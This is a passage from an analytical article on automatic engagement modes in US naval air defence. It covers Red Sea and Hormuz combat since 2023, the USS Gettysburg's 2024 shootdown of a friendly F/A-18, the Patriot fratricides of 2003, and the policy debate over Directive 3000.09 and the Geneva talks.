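Another group built an experimental display for the captain and the tactical action officer. It plotted a track's altitude and range over time, so they could see at a glance whether the track was climbing, and listed the evidence for and against treating it as a threat. Officers who tried the display in simulated engagements needed fewer exchanges to clarify the situation, spotted more of the important tracks early and took more defensive action against real threats. These results bear closely on the Vincennes errors, but they come from a laboratory. It is less clear how soon the Navy installed such displays, or made the changes Fogarty had recommended,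 on its ships.

No Aegis ship is known to have shot down another airliner since 1988. That is weak evidence that the reforms worked, because few American ships came under air attack for most of those years. The air attacks that began in late 2023 were a harder test.

### Combat since 2023

After the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023, the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement that controls much of Yemen, began firing missiles and drones at ships in the Red Sea. By December 2024 they had tried to attack US Navy forces more than 200 times, according to a Navy chart described by Air Force Times. Breaking Defense reported in January 2025 that American carrier groups had brought down hundreds of drones and missiles. A Navy officer said in The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* that more than 30 US surface warships took part in the fighting.

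The same officer said that the Navy had found several faults in the Aegis software that put crews at risk in defensive combat. According to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025), ships on station could not wait for the normal update cycle, so engineers had to correct the code during the fighting. Faster updates also give crews less time to learn how a new version behaves.

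In the best-known Phalanx engagement of the campaign, on 30 January 2024, the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx to shoot down a Houthi missile that had come within a nautical mile of the ship (Ziezulewicz 2024, *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely*). It was the first time in the campaign that a ship had needed the gun. American destroyers had stopped earlier missiles at eight miles or more, officials told CNN, in a report quoted in The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer*.

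At 300 metres per second, a missile eight miles away is more than 40 seconds from the ship, and one a nautical mile away is six seconds from it. The gun may have fired by itself, but the timing does not prove it. Six seconds is too short to identify a track from scratch, but Phalanx locks on about half a minute before impact, so a sailor operating it in manual would have had time to press the button. A defence official declined to tell The War Zone how Gravely had shot the missile down.

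The closest thing to a public description of automatic engagement is in Naval News' *Suicide Drones Closed Within a Mile of U.S. Destroyer Defending Israel*, about the destroyer USS Thomas Hudner, which was helping to defend Israel in June 2025. The ship hit an attack drone with a missile at less than a mile. A second drone then appeared close behind the first, too near for the ship's missiles, and the article reports that the ship's "combat management system decided" to engage it with the five-inch deck gun. The third shot hit the drone a few hundred feet from the ship.

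That wording could mean that the computer fired the gun, or that it selected the gun and a sailor then fired it. If the drone was propeller-driven and flying at about 50 metres per second, it took roughly half a minute to cover the last mile, long enough for somebody to approve the shot.

The 2026 fighting with Iran has brought heavier attacks, but reports give no more detail about which modes crews used. KSL's *US destroys 6 Iranian small boats, shoots down missiles, drones, admiral says* reported that on 4 May US forces intercepted Iranian cruise missiles and drones while trying to reopen the Strait of Hormuz to shipping. Three days later, Iran launched missiles, drones and small boats at the destroyers USS Truxtun, USS Rafael Peralta and USS Mason as they passed through the strait. None was hit, according to U.S. Central Command's *CENTCOM Protects U.S. Warships Transiting Strait of Hormuz*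 (2026). Crews write saturation doctrine for mixed attacks like this one, so it would have been a natural occasion to use Auto-Special. Pulse Nigeria's *US Navy destroys Iranian missile facilities following attack on ships* lists Phalanx among the weapons used that day, but this is weak evidence, and it doesn't establish whether a person or the system fired the guns.

Another destroyer, USS Spruance, shot down twelve drones and four anti-ship cruise missiles during its 2026 deployment, according to Bahtic (*US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East*, 2026). But Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed in September that it had hit two American destroyers with ballistic missiles (Naval Today, *Iran says ballistic missiles struck two US Navy destroyers*, 2026). That claim comes from one side in the war and needs confirmation.

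Public accounts of these engagements do not establish that any ship used Auto-Special or AAW Auto. The Navy has reason to keep the settings secret, since an enemy who knew them could plan around them. As a result, nobody outside the Navy can count how many of the hundreds of successful shots the system fired automatically, or how often a crew stopped it from making a mistake.

### USS Gettysburg, 22 December 2024

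Early on 22 December 2024, local time, the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistakenly fired two SM-2 missiles at F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier USS Harry S. Truman. The cruiser was in charge of air defence for the carrier's strike group. One missile destroyed a jet, whose two crew ejected and survived. The other narrowly missed a second jet. The Navy released its investigation on 4 December 2025. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the incident to a lack of joint training, poor cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, the Navy's term for speaking up insistently when a superior or colleague seems to be making a mistake.

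Gettysburg had operated with the group she was defending on only seven of the previous 45 days, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). Before the deployment, a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a ten-day joint exercise to two days. Gettysburg's officers had no part in planning the air strikes on Yemen that the carrier launched that evening, and her watch team did not understand when the aircraft would leave and return.

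The Houthis struck back sooner than the crew expected. The strike group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones that night, according to a US official cited in The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*. Commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to hunt for incoming drones and missiles, which surprised Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, so much that he called his superiors about it. Air Force Times reported that observers on the cruiser later believed all the friendly aircraft had landed. Anything still flying towards the carrier was therefore likely to look like an attack.

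Two systems should have corrected that belief. One was Link 16, a radio data network through which ships and aircraft share their tracks and each aircraft broadcasts its position and identity. It had been unreliable for weeks and failed for about three hours that evening, but it came back more than two hours before the shooting. The other was IFF, which military aircraft now use in an encrypted form called Mode 5 that only friendly forces can answer. Gettysburg's IFF display sometimes showed old replies, left out Mode 5 replies, or failed to match its data with data from the network that pools the ships' radar tracks. According to one account cited by Defense-Aerospace, the ship's identification systems broke down eleven times a day on average.

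The cruiser then reduced her radar coverage so that her helicopter could land safely, while the radar on the early-warning aircraft overhead was also giving trouble. At the same time, a new watch took over in the combat information center, and nobody had told them about the IFF fault, according to The Washington Times (2025). The jets appeared on their screens as "unknown" tracks, and the operators mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

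### The two missiles

Hodges decided to fire, and the cruiser launched the first missile at about 2325Z on 21 December. The crew of the nearer Super Hornet watched it, thinking it was meant for a drone. Then it turned towards them and they ejected. About a minute later, a second crew, who had recently refuelled from the first jet, saw another missile turn towards them. The pilot lit his afterburners. The missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them, roughly 100 feet, and fell into the sea. Gettysburg also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

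Somebody called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." On the carrier, the strike group's lawyer noticed that a supposed enemy missile now had the markings of a friendly track. Word of a possible mistake spread among the staff, but the battle watch captain, supervising the fight for the admiral, gave no order to break off or cease fire for almost five minutes. Investigators concluded that the admiral should have stopped the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*.

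Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who had commanded three Aegis cruisers, described the admiral's role as command by negation in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, an article published in early 2025, before the Navy released its findings. The admiral could veto the decisions of Gettysburg's captain, just as a crew supervising Aegis in Auto-Special can veto the computer's. On this night the supervisors had about a minute between the two launches, and they did not use their veto. The comparison is loose because they were supervising a human captain rather than a machine, but it shows that a right to intervene is of little use when the people who hold it are unsure what is happening.

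Eyer also wrote that Aegis automatically sends a Mode 5 query to the target before any missile launch, and will not fire if the target gives a valid friendly reply. He believed that faults in Command and Decision, the Aegis computer, had held up Mode 5 replies, identity reports from Link 16 and reports about the target's radar emissions that night. He wrote that one operator had received a friendly reply from the jet before the helicopter landing, and that another had recognised its radar but reported it by pressing a button instead of speaking. Eyer relied on people who knew parts of the story, so these details are less certain than the official findings. The Navy has since confirmed that there was a problem with the IFF software. An officer told The War Zone that it affected ships across the fleet, not just cruisers.

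If Eyer is right, the safeguard depended on the replies it received, so when one went missing the computer would not block the shot, and the crew did not know that the check had become unreliable. On Vincennes the recorded data were correct but people misread them, whereas on Gettysburg the equipment left out some of what the crew needed and they trusted their screens anyway. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reported that investigators criticised the Gettysburg crew for relying too much on the ship's technology.

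The investigators did not think the equipment excused the captain. They called his decision to engage "neither reasonable nor prudent" and found that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent it. Hodges left the ship in January 2025. Air Force Times describes him as relieved of his post, while Eyer wrote that the Navy had not fired him. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted part of the blame in his endorsement, writing that he had failed to assess the risk building up in the strike group. His admission was more open than anything in Crist's or Crowe's 1988 endorsements.

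Nothing in the published findings shows that Gettysburg was using an automatic setting. Investigators wrote of the captain's "decision to shoot", which points to a human in the loop, and they judged that decision at length, which would be odd if the launch had been automatic. The evidence is not conclusive, because the Navy blacked out more of this investigation than of the three others it released that day, and a censor would probably remove details of the settings.

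By December 2025 the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting the Aegis faults and begun 15 training initiatives, officials told The War Zone. The training was meant to address a recurring failure to act on warnings. On Vincennes, an officer warned that the aircraft might be commercial, but this did not stop the engagement. Thirty-six years later, Eyer wrote, somebody on the carrier announced over the air defence circuit that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully enough for anyone to act on it.

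## How officers and analysts use the record for and against full autonomy

On the night that Gettysburg fired at American jets, the strike group shot down four missiles and drones. Officers who defend automatic engagement are thinking of much larger attacks. Galluch told Scharre that he wanted a person in the loop whenever possible, but that "there comes a time when you can get overwhelmed". He kept Auto-Special for that situation, which he called "kill or be killed".

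Galdorisi and Tangredi (2021), both retired Navy captains, argue more broadly in *Algorithms of Armageddon* that combat often moves too fast for people to reach the right decision, and that some past tragedies happened because officers lacked the right information in time. They want AI to help crews decide "faster, with fewer people and fewer mistakes". The U.S. Naval Institute's *Don't Be Afraid of the Robots* (2019) urged the Navy to go "further and faster" on autonomy, citing Chinese and Russian plans. But a display that shows at a glance whether an aircraft is climbing would address Galdorisi and Tangredi's complaint at least as well as a weapon that fires by itself.

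Even Hawley, a leading critic of automated air defence, accepts the saturation argument. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he drew on more than 35 years as an engineering psychologist working with the Army's Patriot missile system. He wrote that a large missile attack clearly calls for near-autonomous operation, and that supervisors who trust the automation too little can hold it back when it should act. So there is little dispute about supervised automatic fire to defend a ship under mass attack. Anyone who wants to remove the supervisors needs a further argument, and the two that draw most on the naval record concern Flight 655 and the long service of Aegis and Phalanx.

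### Would automation have spared Flight 655?

Scharre opposes rushing into full autonomy, but he wrote in 2018 that human error caused the Vincennes shootdown and that more automation might have helped. The airliner was on a commercial route and answering IFF queries, so "well-crafted Aegis doctrine should not have fired". In his view, a computer would have been able to handle the information that overwhelmed the crew.

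Scharre repeats the story that an Iranian F-14 took off beside the airliner, which Fogarty's findings contradict. His claim about doctrine does not depend on that story, and the tapes mostly support the claim. They show the airliner climbing steadily and transmitting only a Mode III code. Just before the launch it was at about 3,800 metres and flying at roughly 195 metres per second, so a doctrine statement written for fast, sea-skimming missiles would not have covered it.

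A statement that covers attacking fighters is much harder to write. An F-14 can climb, fly at 195 metres per second and send a Mode III code, just as the airliner did. A statement broad enough to cover an F-14 by its movement alone would also cover the airliner, and one that exempted every aircraft sending a Mode III code would let attackers disguise themselves easily by sending one. A captain would therefore probably want the statement to use the track's identity as well. On Vincennes, a standing instruction and a sailor's F-14 label gave the track the wrong identity.

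If the crew had set Aegis to engage any assumed enemy aircraft that came within 20 miles, the distance at which Vincennes had announced she would fire, it would have fired when the airliner crossed that line. Rogers waited more than a minute longer before firing, and a correct report during that time could still have saved the aircraft.

A better rule might have required, before firing, a fighter's radar emissions, which Rogers was waiting for, or excluded aircraft on the airliner's usual route. Aegis would probably have held fire under such a rule, but it is easier to write one knowing what happened in 1988. The tapes do support using more automation to check people, for example by warning a captain that an aircraft reported as diving is climbing, but this does not require the computer to fire.

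### "We already have this"

Aegis, Phalanx, Patriot and some attack drones have been able to choose and engage targets under defined conditions for decades. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) criticizes the debate for often treating autonomy in lethal weapons as a future development. The group cites this history in arguing for certification of such weapons before the military awards contracts. Others argue from the same history that full autonomy is a small step, since navies have used automatic fire for forty years.

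Scharre answered them in an interview with the Army magazine Army AL&T, before his book came out. He said the equivalent of a fully autonomous weapon would be an Aegis ship set to Auto-Special and pointed towards enemy territory, with everybody getting off. In the book, he put the idea to Galluch, who had no immediate answer for the first time in a four-hour interview. Galluch then said he would build trust in such a system through computer modelling, real-world tests and live firing, but he still expected "a Vincennes-like response" at first. He said the Navy had taken thirty years to understand Aegis, and a fully autonomous weapon would start from nothing.

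Scharre also rejects the common argument that machines need only make fewer mistakes than people. He asks how much damage a weapon could do before anyone stopped it, since identical machines repeat the same error in situations that different people may judge differently. The Gettysburg case gives this some support, because the IFF software fault affected ships across the fleet.

His reply depends on how well a crew can intervene, and a crew may not intervene in time. A Phalanx firing 50 rounds a second can destroy an aircraft before anyone reacts, and the admiral's staff did not stop Gettysburg's second missile. Crews have more influence before the shooting starts, when they write the rules, test them and decide whether to activate them. The commander of an uncrewed weapon can do much of that too. But if the first shot goes wrong, an unsupervised weapon would carry on, while a crew that sees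 the mistake can at least turn the key before the system engages the next target.

### The Patriot accidents of 2003

Patriot crews could also intervene. In semi-automatic mode an operator must approve each engagement, and in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among aircraft that are harder to tell apart, and its automatic mode gives operators few ways to influence it.

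During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot system classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the crew engaged it. Commanders then left the system in automatic but put the launchers on standby to allow a second look before anything fired. When radar interference created a false missile track, an officer ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only meant to prepare, but because the system was still in automatic, the first available launcher fired, and the missile's seeker found a US Navy F-18.

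An Aegis ship is in a similar state when Auto-Special is active and the firing key is at red. If a track already meets the doctrine's conditions, turning the key to green is an order to fire. The officer in Galluch's simulator knew this because the crew had just activated the doctrine for a demonstration. The Patriot officer had either forgotten about the mode or never known about it, and an Aegis officer who takes over a watch during an attack could make the same mistake.

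Hawley thought the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army had cut training and used less experienced crews, although he had written a paper on the dangers in 1992. He concluded that a system run by a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, and that the official requirement for human control often meant little more than "a warm body" at the console. The general who asked for his help described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and people are bad at watching a machine for hours and then stepping in at the right second.

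He was more hopeful about Aegis. He told Scharre that the Navy had spent heavily on learning to avoid another Vincennes and that its leaders were "absolutely paranoid" about a repeat. Aegis crews used their equipment every day at sea and learned from the results, while deployed Patriot crews mostly watched their screens. The Army also judged commanders by how many trained crews they had ready, which discouraged demanding exercises that some crews would fail. Scharre added that Aegis captains approve rules written for their own ship, whereas Patriot operators rely on rules from the system's designers. Phalanx is closer to Patriot in this respect.

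Scharre wrote in 2018 that there had been no "similar incident" in the nearly thirty years since Vincennes shot down an airliner. Gettysburg, another Aegis cruiser, has since fired at friendly fighters that its crew had misidentified, though nobody died. The Navy's investigators blamed poor joint training and cohesion, which fits Hawley's theory that safety depends on practice and culture. But the accident also undermines his optimism about the Navy, because one badly prepared deployment was enough for this kind of mistake to happen again.

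Supporters of automation can reply that people made the mistake again, and that a change in the flight plan would not have confused a computer. But the ship's identification equipment was faulty, and an automatic engagement might have relied on the same missing replies. Whether a doctrine statement would have protected the jets depends on how they were flying and how strict the crew had made its limits.

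### Years at sea and hours of automatic fire

The quiet decades before Gettysburg are also weaker evidence about Auto-Special than they seem. Galluch sailed the Gulf for months with no weapons doctrine active, and told Scharre that crews do not activate one unless they expect a fight. Scharre later told the 80,000 Hours podcast that militaries had not widely used the automatic modes of their air defences in conflict.

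An accident-free record is weaker evidence that an automatic mode is safe if crews rarely used it. If a system runs for n years without an accident, and accidents occur independently at a constant rate, one can be about 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 3/n a year. Suppose a fleet completes 2,000 ship-years without a wrongful automatic engagement. If the automatic mode was live throughout, the upper limit is 0.0015 accidents per ship-year, or one in about 670 ship-years. If crews used it for only one hour in every thousand, they have just two ship-years of experience with it. The upper limit is then 1.5 accidents per ship-year of use, which is too high to show that the mode is safe.

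These figures are invented, because the Navy does not publish the real ones. Tests that crews run with the key at red add some evidence, but not about how the system performs against an enemy trying to confuse it. Combat since 2023 may have added a good deal of experience, but the Navy keeps secret which modes the ships used. Critics have the same difficulty with Phalanx, because nobody can calculate an accident rate from the few known accidents without knowing how often crews have left it in automatic.

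### Has air defence made weak control seem normal?

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, focus more on what governments have come to accept than on accident rates. They catalogued 28 air defence systems and looked closely at the loss of Flight 655, the Patriot accidents and the shootdowns of airliners over Ukraine in 2014 and Iran in 2020. They argue that militaries handed one task after another to machines until operators had "minimal but impossibly complex roles". In their account, few people objected, and an unspoken norm developed that this much human control was appropriate.

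Vincennes is an awkward example for critics of full autonomy. People took every step that led to the launch, so a supporter of automation could argue that people had too large a role. Galluch's reluctance to activate doctrine also suggests that automatic fire has not become routine in the US Navy, even if it has elsewhere.

Bode and Watts are more persuasive on what control requires. They say that operators must understand how the system works and where it is weak, know enough about the situation around them, and be able to question the system's output. The watch team on Gettysburg did not know about the IFF fault or when the jets would return, and they relied too much on their screens. The crew met none of these conditions, yet a human decided to fire both missiles, which would have satisfied a rule that only required a human in the loop.

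### Is the open sea a special case?

Some writers who distrust autonomous weapons on land are more willing to accept them at sea. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading an Army Ranger platoon in a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was in one place, so he gave permission to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. He concludes that machines can inform such decisions but must not make them in close ground combat. He says autonomous weapons "may work" over open ocean and in structured airspace, where there is less clutter.

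The American Mind's *Machines Under Command* argues that telling targets apart would be "nearly trivial" in a declared war zone in the Taiwan Strait with few civilians present, and that hesitation could lead to the loss of American ships and sailors.

This may be true of attacks on ships, because warships are large and slow, but it is much less convincing for air defence. Flight 655 was on a normal commercial route over water, and Gettysburg's targets were returning to the carrier it was protecting. Ramos's own mistake resembles Gettysburg's, since in both cases the people in charge believed a picture that seemed consistent, and less clutter does not help much when the identification is wrong.

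In *What a Destroyer XO Should Demand from Onboard AI in 2027*, written from the point of view of a destroyer's second-in-command, Babick (2026) is more cautious. He wants AI to assist sailors in every part of naval warfare, "not as a replacement for judgment", and asks whether they will trust the software enough to use it and still think for themselves. His main examples are maintenance, ship's logs and emergency procedures, so the article bears only indirectly on weapons. He also insists that the software work without a network, because an enemy may jam communications. Jamming is one of the better arguments for full autonomy, since an uncrewed ship that loses its link must either act alone or stop fighting. It is also a reason to doubt that anyone could supervise such a ship reliably from a distance.

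### Directive 3000.09 and the Geneva talks

US policy already treats the defence of ships as a special case. Deputy Defense Secretary Ash Carter issued Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rules on autonomy in weapons, in 2012, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The current version, *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), was described on its release as "not a major policy change", Breaking Defense reported. It requires weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This wording does not require a human in the loop, and Horowitz's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) treats the belief that it does as a myth.

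A new autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before development and again before the military fields it. The Department of Defense exempts several kinds of weapon from this review, including operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships or bases against "time-critical or saturation attacks". These weapons must be for use against "materiel" targets, meaning equipment and not people. Aegis and Phalanx fit this description closely. An aircraft presumably counts as materiel even with passengers inside, so the wording would not by itself protect an airliner. Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's requirements for testing, training and human judgement.

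The exemption combines Galluch's argument about saturation with Scharre's insistence on supervision. But the 2023 directive also exempts supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vessels. The supervisor of such a vessel may be far away and dependent on a radio link, a situation closer to Scharre's empty Aegis ship than to the Navy's experience with crewed ships. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and only doctrine and policy keep them semi-autonomous. A commander could remove that restraint without changing the hardware.

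On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, a deadline that NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put in early September. Small Wars Journal (2026) reported that officials must then review the directive every year. A week after the memorandum, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rushed revision could lead to more friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also warned that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded weapons into causing such incidents to get host countries to restrict American forces. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new version or whether the exemption for ships will change.

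Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. According to Bode and Watts, participants have generally not regarded existing air defences as a problem, because they assume militaries operate them within strict limits. The talks' expert group had a mandate to draw up elements of an international instrument, without deciding in advance what kind, and to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026.

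The drafters of such an instrument will have to decide how to treat ships' defences. A rule against any weapon that selects and engages targets without human approval would cover Auto-Special and AAW Auto. At least 89 militaries use air defence systems of some kind, so many governments will probably want an exemption like the Pentagon's. Bode and Watts would prefer a treaty that requires operators to understand the system and the situation and to be able to question the system's targeting, so a navy could not comply just by keeping a crew aboard.
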